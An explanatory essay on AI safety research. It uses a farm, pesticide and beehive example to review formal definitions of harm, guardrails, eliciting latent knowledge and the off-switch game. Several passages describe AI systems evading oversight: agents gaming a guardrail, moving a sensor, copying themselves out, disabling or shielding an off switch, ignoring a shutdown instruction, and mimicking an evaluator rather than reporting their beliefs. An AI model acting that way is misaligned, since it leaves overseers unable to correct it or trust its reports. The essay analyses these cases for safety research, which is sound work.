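Models label harm more consistently when they work from the same text. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* gave three models from different companies the same detailed definitions of three kinds of harm. In every category, the models were unanimous more often than three human annotators, who had the same definitions but didn't always apply them. This consistency is an advantage if the definition is good, but if the definition doesn't mention hives, three models that follow it faithfully will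 all fail to count a dead hive as a harm.

### Compared with what?

A definition such as "the hive dies" describes only the outcome. When people say that someone caused harm, they usually also compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Suppose a mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A strong drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer the mild one because the strong one kills some people who would have lived without it.

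Their definition measures harm against a *default action*, in this case no treatment. For each patient, it asks how much better off she would have been under the default action. If she would have been worse off, the harm is zero. In symbols, with U for how good an outcome is for the patient:

harm = the average of max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action))

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the mild drug's harm is 0. The strong drug kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived untreated, so its harm is 0.1. It also saves 40% of patients, who would have died untreated, compared with 30% for the mild drug. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so an agent that only maximises expected survival has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues therefore give harm extra weight, using a number they call harm aversion, which somebody has to choose.

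A formula based only on outcomes can't capture this, because the outcome is the same whether the drug or the disease killed the patient. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues can in principle, because its probability of harm can depend on the theory and the action as well as the outcome. But the theory then has to cover what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, which no trial can observe directly. Richens and colleagues calculate that outcome from a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on others. Where the model is unknown, they can only put an upper limit on the harm.

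The default action matters even more. Suppose Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. She hasn't harmed him if the default is that she keeps them. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for them, the default is that she hands them over, so she has harmed him. On the farm, suppose the new pesticide kills fewer bees than last year's product. It harms the bees if the default is not spraying, but benefits them if the default is last year's product. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default.

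Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to any use of a default action. In their example, a doctor follows the clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than her illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor took the default, so the definition gives zero harm. They think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Likewise, if a farm agent's default were to follow the instructions on the label, the definition would give zero harm whenever the agent followed them, however many bees died.

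They instead use a *default utility*, the level of well-being the person could normally expect. An action harms someone if she ends up below that level and the action, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. The patient expected not to become much sicker, so the reaction was a harm even though the doctor followed the rules.

The definition also handles cases where one cause acts just before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. If we only compare this with what would have happened without the heart attack, there is no harm, because he would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. Without the heart attack, he would then have lived, so the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues reach similar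 verdicts by counting only some of the causal paths from an action to its outcome. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeller extra freedom to get the desired result.

Beckers and colleagues' own definition also leaves plenty of freedom in deciding what counts as harm. If a diner doesn't tip a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, they take the default to be receiving a tip, so the diner harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, he didn't. The causes, the actions and the money are the same in both places, so the default utility, a normative input, determines whether the diner did harm. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for setting it. They consider this flexibility an advantage because it lets people identify exactly what they disagree about, as when a family and a hospital dispute whether a missed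 tumour harmed a patient.

Someone also has to choose which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence and injures the driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. Beckers and colleagues count this as harm but not as *strict harm*, which requires that the alternative wouldn't have been worse. Bob says the car should have warned him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes a warning as a third option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The farm has a similar option, which is to spray after dark, when the bees are in the hive. If the designers include only spraying by day and losing the whole crop, they leave out the alternative that matters most to the beekeeper.

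A guardrail can use either definition, as long as the result is a yes or a no. The definition by Beckers and colleagues already produces that. Richens and colleagues measure an amount of harm, so a designer would also have to decide how much is too much. Both definitions make "harm" more precise, but they require people to make more decisions than the council's limit on the well did.

### The 2026 guardrail

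LawZero's newer design, described in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper on the Predictor, lets the designers name a harmful event in ordinary language instead of defining harm mathematically. The system returns "no prediction" if releasing an answer would raise the odds of that event too much compared with withholding it.

Withholding the answer is the baseline for measuring harm here, as the default action is for Richens and colleagues. Suppose the guardrail blocks any advice that at least triples the odds of harm, and the farmer asks whether to use the new pesticide. If he sprays it, the chance of harm is 0.54, or odds of about 1.17 to 1. If he would spray nothing without an answer, with a 0.05 chance of harm, the advice to spray multiplies the odds by about 22, and the guardrail blocks it. But if he would otherwise use last year's product, with a 0.6 chance of harm, the same advice slightly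 lowers the odds, and the guardrail allows it.

Bengio and colleagues say that when an agent takes actions, the system needs a conservative default action or policy to fall back on. They don't supply one, and it isn't obvious what it would be on a farm with a pest outbreak.

They give three examples of harmful events:

- The system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for example by copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to turn off monitoring.
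- The system has caused economic, computational or political resources to become concentrated in a single actor beyond a specified threshold.
- A chatbot has caused severe mental-health harm to a certain number of users who were healthy at the start.

These are easier to recognise as bad than a trace of pesticide, but the designers still have to decide what "meaningfully" and "severe" mean, how much concentration is too much, and how many users must suffer for it to count as harm.

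The examples are also all harms that would take many coordinated errors to cause, which matters for the paper's main theorem. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a *dangerous* Predictor, defined as one that raises the log-odds of the harmful event over the whole period of use by more than a set limit, even with the guardrail in place. The bound is small if dangerous Predictors are rare among untrained ones with similar accuracy, and training doesn't make them much more common. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are rare because so many errors are needed. To harm 100 users, for example, a chatbot might have to get 100 dangerous messages past the guardrail for each of them, or 10,000 in all. If only 1% of Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000. They stress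 that these numbers are only illustrative, and neither of the quantities in the actual bound can be calculated directly in practice.

The same arithmetic is much less reassuring on the farm. One spraying can contaminate the well, so a single mistaken approval is enough, and 1% of Predictors would make that mistake. The guardrail can still check for contamination, but the argument that dangerous Predictors are extremely rare doesn't apply here. So the choice of harmful event affects both what the guardrail blocks and how much protection the theorem offers.

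Bengio and colleagues do not study honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people misusing an honest Predictor. They also leave out whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard, and whether agents built on top of the Predictor are safe. A Predictor whose data included no evidence about bees could therefore approve the spraying, and this would not count as the kind of failure they study.

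They also don't claim to know which events designers should choose. They write that identifying the right one in a way that holds up under optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. In their view, the designers' choice doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. Nobody trains the Predictor to bring about or prevent the harmful event, so a mistake in describing the event can't become a mistaken goal, which is a real advantage over giving an AI a badly worded objective.

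But an agent whose proposals go through the guardrail does apply optimisation pressure. Suppose the harmful event is defined only as contamination of the well, and the agent proposes pesticides from a catalogue in order of crop yield, highest first. The guardrail blocks every product that washes into the groundwater. The products it allows are more likely to stick to leaves and flowers, where the bees feed. A longer catalogue gives the agent a better chance of finding a pesticide that protects the crop and leaves the well clean but kills the hive.

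## Can more data teach the guardrail what harm really is?

The council's definition of harm left out the hive, so the agent could find a pesticide that spared the well but killed the hive. The designers could give the guardrail several theories of harm and use evidence to choose between them, instead of writing a complete definition. This worked for the soil, where one contaminated reading was enough to make gravel more likely than clay.

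Evidence could distinguish between clay and gravel because the two theories predicted different readings. Each reading multiplied the odds of clay over gravel by its probability under the clay theory divided by its probability under the gravel theory.

Suppose that under theory A only contamination of the well counts as harm, while under theory B the death of a hive does too. The theories make the same predictions about the soil, the chemical, the weather and the bees. The agent's data contain sensor readings and crop yields, but no record of whether harm occurred. Each observation is therefore equally probable under both theories, so it multiplies the odds between them by 1. If the designers started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of A, the odds will still be 99 to 1 after a million readings. A camera on the hive wouldn't change them either, because it would show how many bees die but not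 whether their deaths count as harm.

This can make the simpler of the two rules in the 2024 paper fail permanently. Suppose the ground is known to be silt, and A puts the chance of harm there at 0.04 while B puts it at 0.5. The product is 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.0396 for A and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for B, so the rule uses A's estimate because its product is larger. If B is right, the true risk is 0.5, and no amount of data will correct the bound. Bengio and colleagues exclude this case by assuming, for that rule, that no two theories make identical predictions about the data.

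Their shortlist rule doesn't need this assumption. B stays on the shortlist if α is at most 0.01, and the guardrail then blocks the spraying. But a theory that counts mowing a field as harm can predict the same data. If that theory also starts with a probability of 1%, the data will never remove it, and the guardrail will block mowing too.

### When the sensor fails

If the designers let the sensor in the well record H, theories that disagree about H will make different predictions. Bengio and colleagues describe a possible problem with this at the end of the theoretical part of their 2024 paper. They compare two theories that differ only in what H = 1 means. In one it means that harm occurred, and in the other it means that the system recorded harm. While the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative odds stay the same.

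Suppose "harm occurred" starts with a probability of 75% and "harm recorded" with 25%. The ground is gravel, so each spraying has an 85% chance of pushing the well over the limit. Lightning disconnects the sensor, which shows zero from then on, and the farmer sprays three times by hand. "Harm occurred" assumes the record is always correct, so it gives a clean record after a spraying only a 15% chance. "Harm recorded" gives it a 100% chance, because a disconnected sensor can only show zero. Each spraying therefore multiplies the odds of "harm occurred" by 0.15.

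| Sprayings since the lightning | "Harm occurred" | "Harm recorded" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 6% | 94% |
| 3 | 1% | 99% |

The theory "harm occurred" matches what people meant, but it is ruled out because "harm recorded" better describes where the data come from. With α = 0.05, "harm occurred" is still on the shortlist after two sprayings but drops off after the third. The guardrail then estimates only the chance that the sensor will show contamination, which is zero, and approves the next spraying. The theorem behind the shortlist doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers the theory that generates the data, which here is "harm recorded".

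An agent could also cause the failure. The 2024 paper considers a record that matches real harm except in a few situations that are hard to reach. An agent whose proposals the guardrail keeps blocking might learn to bring about one of those situations, for example by moving the sensor into a bucket of rainwater.

Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If α is small enough, both theories will very probably stay on the shortlist for as long as the recording works. If "harm occurred" also covers tampering with the record, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to move the sensor. Blocking the first attempt matters most because, once the sensor has been moved, false records start to count against the theory that would have led the guardrail to block the move.

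This doesn't help against lightning, which the guardrail can't block. Somebody also has to decide what counts as tampering, because cleaning the sensor or replacing it with a better one changes its readings too. The remedy therefore adds another normative input.

Better data can sometimes separate the two theories. While the sensor is disconnected, the farmer could take a bottle of well water to a laboratory and enter the result as H. If the laboratory finds contamination, that refutes the theory that harm is whatever the sensor shows, but not the theory that harm is whatever the laboratory reports. The laboratory may not test for the substances the pesticide breaks down into. A better instrument rules out one rival theory, but another remains if the new instrument can also be wrong.

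### Getting a system to report what it believes

A system that accurately predicts the sensor's readings may have learned a detailed model of the soil, the water and the sensor's wiring. That model might represent the well as contaminated while the sensor shows zero. The trainers would like the system to report this, but they can't check its answer because they have no way to test the water.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 as *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which means getting a system to report what it believes about *latent* variables, the ones its trainers can't observe directly. The co-author who presented the 2024 guardrail paper on the Alignment Forum thought that getting its harm estimates would require solving ELK, and that Bengio would probably agree.

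Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent training as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others, including the system's answers and the score it receives for them. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the system may be able to infer it. But the trainers have no measurement of sunshine, so the score can't depend on whether an answer about sunshine is correct.

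Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which give whatever the system's own model of the world makes most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken signal gives an honest but untruthful decision. A referee who overrules accurate signals because he wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes is also honest. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a capable enough system with enough information. This suggests that trainers could produce an honest system by rewarding correct answers.

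Trainers reward the answers they judge to be correct. Suppose engineers train a system to say whether pieces of code work, and every label they give is right. The system could learn to predict whether the code works or what an engineer would say about it. Either way, it would get a perfect score in training, but the two predictions would differ on code with a fault too subtle for any engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call a system that learned to predict the engineer's verdict an *evaluation simulator*.

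The result is worse if the system can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes in training. For example, an inspector might judge well water by its colour and pass any water that looks clear. A system trained on his verdicts gets the highest score by predicting them, including the mistaken ones. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, every system that performs optimally in such training is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the system can't predict them.

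Their main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes at all in training. It needs these conditions:

- the score rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess
- the evaluator would make a mistake in at least one situation outside the training set
- the training method is *indifferent* between systems that perform optimally in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them

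Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof compares a system that aims to give the answer most likely to be true with one that aims to match the evaluator. Both give the same answers in training and perform optimally, so the training method could produce either one. Their answers differ in the situation where the evaluator is wrong.

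The conclusion follows almost directly from the third condition, and the theorem does not address how likely an evaluation simulator is. The definition would count a training method as indifferent even if it produced honest systems every time, as long as the developers had no way of knowing this. Friedl and colleagues rule out certainty based on behaviour alone. The theorem might not apply to a method that inspected the system's internal workings, or that had a known tendency to favour honest systems. The word "impossibility" in the title therefore overstates the result, though developers who want to rely on such a tendency still have to show that it exists.

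In another respect, the problem is worse for a harm guardrail than the theorem shows, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables and that every question refers to exactly one variable. "Is the well over the legal limit?" fits this assumption, but "Will spraying harm the village?" doesn't, because the villagers disagree about whether a trace of the spray in their water counts as harm. Even a perfectly honest system could therefore answer a different question from the one a villager had in mind.

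### Does Scientist AI avoid the theorem?

Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems without goals, and name Scientist AI as an example. Their theorem doesn't fit Scientist AI exactly, because it is about systems that assert a single best guess, whereas LawZero's Predictor gives probabilities. Statisticians can score forecasts so that a forecaster does best by reporting her real probabilities, but only if they know the actual outcome. Nobody can supply that outcome for a latent variable, so reporting probabilities is not enough to get around the problem.

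LawZero's 2026 paper on the Predictor, which Francis Rhys Ward also co-wrote, proposes a different way of training that starts with how the data are written. Bengio and colleagues would mark every record as either a factual observation or a *communication act*, a statement that a particular source said something at a particular time. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else is a communication act. The data can include "On 3 May, a villager said that the well was contaminated" even if the well was clean.

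This lets the trainers ask separately whether the well was contaminated on 3 May and whether an inspector would say it was. An ordinary language model learns mainly from what people write, so it can easily confuse the two. The Predictor is supposed to give them different probabilities whenever the inspector might be wrong.

Nobody has observed the answer to the first question, so the Predictor must learn about it another way. A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes unobserved statements that might account for the records. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include that claim as one of these statements. For the villager's complaint, it must propose "the well was contaminated". The Predictor then estimates how probable this is, and training adjusts its estimates according to how well they explain the complaint and the other records. A contaminated well could explain the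 complaint, a sick calf and a laboratory report, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour the simpler explanation, which would lead the Predictor to learn facts about the world rather than merely imitate what people say.

Finally, they require a training objective with exactly one best solution, the Predictor whose answers match the Bayesian posterior on every question it can receive, including questions about latent variables. An evaluation simulator that answered even one of these questions differently would score worse. A training method that reached the best solution would therefore not be indifferent, and the main theorem of Friedl and colleagues wouldn't apply to it.

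The design avoids the theorem on paper, but in practice this depends on an objective that has the required property and on training that gets close enough to its optimum. Bengio and colleagues list both the objective and the sorting of the data as requirements, but haven't yet supplied a finished algorithm for the sorting. Training with limited computing power will also stop short of the optimum, and at that point an honest Predictor and a partly dishonest one could have equally small errors. They concede that ELK is "not fully resolved", because the network might have beliefs that it can't express as statements. They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution, but their argument covers only harms that require many coordinated errors, so it doesn't cover a single spraying.

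A unique best solution also isn't necessarily the right one. Theories A and B, which disagreed about the hive, had well-defined posteriors of 99% and 1%, the same as their priors, because the data had no bearing on the disagreement. A Predictor that reported these numbers would be honest. Similarly, when a fact and an imitation explain the records equally well, only the prior's preference for simplicity favors one over the other. LawZero's design could solve the problem Friedl and colleagues describe, that a system may not report its beliefs, and still leave the beliefs about harm dependent on the prior.

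In the disconnected sensor example, the result depends on how the records are worded. If a record reads "the concentration in the well was zero", the guardrail treats a false statement as fact, and the theory that harm means real contamination loses probability, as it did in the table. If it reads "the sensor displayed zero", the record is true. A theory that harm means real contamination and that sensors sometimes fail then predicts the zeros as well as "harm recorded" does, so its probability stays at 75% however long the sensor is disconnected. LawZero's format allows the second wording, but whoever converts the sensor's output into a statement has to choose it. Bengio and colleagues accept that some records will contain errors, and propose quality checks and more frequent refusals to answer when the data are doubtful.

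### Where the word "harm" gets its meaning

The Predictor also has to connect the word "harm" to something in the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that a word is hard to misinterpret consistently, because it appears in paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and claims by many different people. A theory in which "contaminated" actually meant "contaminated according to the sensor" would need extra clauses to explain the laboratory reports and the sick calf, which would make the theory longer and so lower its prior.

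This argument works well for the word "contaminated", because chemists can check for contamination in many independent ways. It is weaker for "harm", because measurements can't settle whether a trace of contamination that makes nobody ill has harmed the villager who objected to it. The evidence on that question is mostly how people use the word "harm".

Suppose the designers ask whether spraying will harm the villagers. On one reading, harm means illness, which has a probability of 0.01. On another, it also includes drinking a trace of pesticide that someone has refused, which has a probability of 0.9. If the Predictor gives these readings weights of 90% and 10%, the average risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.15 allows the spraying. With weights of 80% and 20%, the average is 0.188 and the guardrail blocks it. The soil, the pesticide and the villagers'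 health are the same in both cases, so the weight given to a reading is a normative input, even if no designer chose it explicitly.

More text could change these weights, since it contains a lot of evidence about what people call harmful. But most of the writers have never drunk from this well. If they usually use "harm" to mean illness, more of their writing will make the guardrail more confident in that reading, whatever the villagers mean. Asking the villagers would produce more relevant evidence, but their answers would still need interpreting, as does people's behavior when an agent learns values from it.

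Bengio and colleagues assume, without claiming to have proved it, that the Predictor will understand words as people intend. They leave this assumption for engineers to test, for instance by checking whether the answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question. Such tests can expose a Predictor that confuses claims with facts, but they can't show which reading of "harm" is correct, because a Predictor could apply the illness reading consistently in every language. The paper requires only that the Predictor not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data justify it. In the example, the Predictor met this standard with both sets of weights, but one set still allowed the farmer to spray.

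### Is a complete definition of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a much broader claim: that no specification can ever capture harm completely. The argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. If half of all situations are harmful and nobody knows which, the uncertainty about any one of them, its *entropy*, is 1 bit. The *mutual information* between harm and a specification is the amount of this uncertainty that the specification removes. A complete specification would remove all of it. Young's theorem is that it always removes less, provided that harm is "external" to the specification:

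mutual information between harm and the specification < entropy of harm

According to the proof, harm contains information that the specification lacks because harm is external. A complete specification would lack nothing, so no specification of something external can be complete.

The conclusion follows from this meaning of "external" alone. The council's legal limit was written down before anyone built the guardrail, so it is external in the ordinary sense, but the guardrail can store all of it. If harm meant only exceeding that limit, the specification would be complete. To apply the theorem to harm in general, Young needs a separate reason to believe that every specification leaves something out.

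One of Young's examples is a hospital that must choose between treating five moderately injured patients and one severely injured patient. Even a perfect medical forecast wouldn't settle which choice does less harm. This illustrates the difference between facts and values well, but it doesn't show that a hospital couldn't write down a complete policy once its staff and patients had agreed on one. Young also argues that no finite learning process can produce a complete model of an ambiguous concept, and calls this a conjecture. The two theories about the hive support a narrower version with far fewer assumptions, which is that whenever two meanings of harm predict the same data, those data can't decide between them.

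The paper proposes dividing the mutual information by the entropy to get a safety score, where 1 would be a complete specification and a lower score means a more dangerous system. It suggests estimating the entropy from how much people disagree, but people can disagree even when the guardrail is missing no information. If two of five villagers object to a trace, the answer of a randomly chosen villager has an entropy of 0.97 bits, even if the guardrail knows which two object. The score also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed harms. A rule that classifies every spraying as harmful scores 0 because it removes no uncertainty about which ones are. It would still protect the well and the hive, but the crop would suffer.

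Young acknowledges that the proof depends on assumptions about external reference that others could challenge, and that treating harm as yes-or-no is a simplification. The paper's practical advice holds despite these objections, because it depends only on specifications usually being incomplete. Young recommends building systems that can recognise when they are unsure what counts as harm, and keeping people able to oversee them.

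## How does an off-switch agent defer to people without a definition of harm?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the off-switch game nine years before Young's paper. In the game, a robot has a reason to accept the human oversight that Young recommends.

An agent with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. For example, a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee can't do that when it's switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a robot would do better by leaving the switch alone.

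### The game on the farm

The robot moves first, and can spray at once, wait for the farmer's answer or switch itself off. Spraying at once includes disabling the switch or bypassing the farmer in some other way. Suppose the robot believes there is a 90% chance that spraying is worth +10 to the farmer and a 10% chance that the chemical would reach the well, which would make spraying worth −50 to him because he cares about the villagers.

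| Robot's move | Farmer's answer | Value if spraying is good | Value if spraying is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray at once | – | +10 | −50 |
| Wait | Allow | +10 | −50 |
| Wait | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | – | 0 | 0 |

Spraying at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. A rational farmer allows the spraying if it is good for him and stops it if it is bad, so deferring to him is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is 5 more than spraying at once.

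Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. With U for the action's value to the human, the gain from waiting over the better of the other two moves is the smaller of two amounts:

- the benefit that switching off would give up: P(U > 0) × the average of U when it is positive, here 9
- the loss that acting at once would risk: P(U < 0) × the average size of U when it is negative, here 5

Neither amount can be negative, so waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both amounts are positive and waiting is strictly better.

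The result holds only if the farmer's answer is connected to the value of spraying. Suppose nobody is at the switch, but lightning trips it 20% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is less than 4, so the robot does better by shielding the switch.

### Where the line falls

A rational farmer stops every action worth less than zero, which is the value of having the robot switched off. So although the game doesn't define harm, an action is in effect harmful if the farmer would do better with the robot switched off.

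Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can set the value of shutdown at zero because adding the same amount to every payoff changes no decision. But the outcome of shutdown may still be bad. Suppose pests will cost the farmer 30 if nobody sprays, whereas spraying would save the crop but cost him 20 in medical bills. Spraying is worth +10 compared with shutdown, so he allows it, although it leaves him worse off than he is today. Shutdown is the baseline for comparison here, as the default action was in the definition by Richens and colleagues. Engineers choose this baseline when they decide what the switch does, such as whether the sprayer closes its valve before it stops.

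The line also applies only to the total. If spraying saves crop worth 15 to the farmer but kills a hive he values at 5, the total is +10, and he allows it. The council's guardrail would block the same spraying once its definition of harm included the hive, however much crop was at stake. The off-switch agent doesn't measure harm separately when an outcome is good on balance.

### A farmer who makes mistakes

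Suppose the farmer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the spraying is good or bad. He then allows only a fraction 1 − e of the good sprayings and lets through a fraction e of the bad ones:

value of waiting = 9 × (1 − e) − 5 × e = 9 − 14e

Spraying at once is still worth 4. Deferring is worth the same when e = 5/14, or about 0.36, and the robot stops deferring when e is higher.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the two kinds of mistake have different probabilities. They treat a human who sometimes errs as a lottery between two rational people, one who wants what is good for her and one who wants the exact opposite. The robot's best move then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of answering correctly in each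 case. On the farm, they give these results:

| Farmer | Good sprayings he stops | Bad sprayings he allows | Value of waiting | Robot's best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0% | 0% | 9 | Wait |
| Errs sometimes | 20% | 20% | 6.2 | Wait |
| Errs often | 40% | 40% | 3.4 | Spray |
| Careless | 0% | 80% | 5 | Wait |
| Nervous | 60% | 0% | 3.6 | Spray |

The last two rows are a problem for anyone who wants the switch to protect the well. The robot consults the careless farmer, who lets most of the bad sprayings through, but bypasses the nervous farmer, who would have stopped them all, because he also stops so many good ones. Waiting is worthwhile only if the losses the farmer prevents outweigh the benefits he wrongly blocks.

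The five numbers are enough to calculate the expected loss from the farmer's mistakes only if those mistakes don't depend on how much is at stake, so Wängberg and colleagues' claim that their result covers any pattern of human error is too strong. Suppose bad sprayings are equally likely to be worth −1 or −99, and the farmer misses only the mild ones. His error rate on bad sprayings is 50% and their average value is −50, so the expected loss calculated from the five numbers is 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5. But the sprayings he misses are worth only −1, so the actual expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05.

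People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a *noisily rational* human, who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the farmer wrongly stops 27% of the sprayings worth +10 but allows only 0.7% of those worth −50, and waiting is worth about 6.5. With β = 50, the farmer stops 45% of the good sprayings and allows 27% of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth 3.6, less than spraying immediately, so the robot sprays.

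### How much uncertainty does deference need?

Theorem 2 sets the robot's uncertainty against the human's mistakes. It assumes that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

gain from waiting = variance of U × human's sensitivity − size of average U × chance of correction

Sensitivity is how much the human's chance of allowing the action rises, on average, for each extra unit of value. A correction is an answer that overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections were random.

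Suppose the robot's belief about the value of spraying is a bell curve with the same average (4) and standard deviation (18) as its belief in the farm game. The farmer allows a worthless spraying 51% of the time, and each extra unit of value adds one percentage point. On average he allows 55% of sprayings and stops 45%. The gain from waiting is 18² × 0.01 − 4 × 0.45 = 1.44, so the robot waits. With the same farmer and a standard deviation of 9, the gain would be 9² × 0.01 − 4 × 0.45 = −0.99, and the robot would spray without asking.

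A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. If it is sure that spraying is worth 4, it treats every press of the switch as a mistake that loses 4. Even if the human is perfectly rational, the robot gains nothing by waiting, since it already knows the answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think deference is always right. In their example, an autonomous car is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so putting a big red off switch on the seat would be irresponsible.

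*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version of the problem in which the human first communicates her preferences and the robot estimates her values from them. When her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about those values, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

Designers could be tempted to make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Suppose they exaggerate the stakes, and the robot believes spraying is worth +20 or −140 instead of +10 or −50. The average is still 4, but the robot now defers to any farmer who errs less than 44% of the time. With a farmer who errs 40% of the time, it waits and averages a real value of 3.4, less than the 4 it would average by spraying without waiting.

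Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a similar trade-off for a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers. The designer knows how values vary across customers, and the robot gets a noisy signal of what its customer wants. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what Bayesian inference from that signal would give. Beyond that point, extra uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait but lowers the value, and the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. A robot that discounts what it has learned about the farmer will wait for approval but may propose the wrong pesticide.

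The gain from asking first can also be very small. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If Rob misheard just over 1.2% of Alice's answers, asking first would no longer be worthwhile.

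Neth points out that Theorem 1 also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is often too hard to compute, so an advanced agent should give some probability to updating incorrectly. Designers might also want an agent to give extra weight to the worst case. Such an agent sometimes does better by its own standard if it refuses free information, because the information could mislead it. So extra caution, the guardrail's main tool, can undo the guarantee that an off-switch agent will ask.

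### More than one question

The original game ends after a single decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends it to many rounds. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the game, and a system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

In Freedman and Gleave's example, there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. The robot proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action is bad, but 99 rounds remain and the other action might be good. It therefore maximizes the human's utility by ignoring the instruction and proposing the second action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot down. The farmer would likewise need one button to reject a pesticide and another to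 shut the system down.

People also make more mistakes when judging longer plans, because these are harder to judge. Breaking a plan into small steps makes each answer more reliable, but it means more questions, which take time to answer. In the farm example, deferring to a rational farmer gains 5, so the robot sprays without asking if the interruption loses him more than that.

Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured by how their agents fail. An agent that disobeys a shutdown instruction typically pauses, gathers information or does something cautious, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. That helps with plans the farmer has seen, but not with one the robot considered too obviously good to mention.

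An agent can also lose out by waiting when other agents are involved. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each defer on their own still defer when other agents are present. If each of two agents expects the other to act without asking, waiting gives the other an advantage, so both may act without asking.

### When the farmer can't see the groundwater

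So far the farmer has known what spraying is worth to him, even if he sometimes pressed the wrong button. In reality he can't see the groundwater. If he knows only what the robot first knew, he thinks spraying is worth 4 on average, so he allows it every time. Waiting for his decision is then worth 4, the same as spraying at once. The gain of 5 from waiting has disappeared, even though he reasoned correctly.

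Suppose the robot now has a probe that shows whether the chemical would reach the well. If it asks before every spraying, the farmer learns nothing from the question and still says yes each time. If it sprays without asking when the ground is safe and asks only when it isn't, and the farmer knows this, he presses the switch whenever it asks, and the arrangement is worth 9. He does better with a robot that sprays without asking nine times out of ten than with one that always asks.

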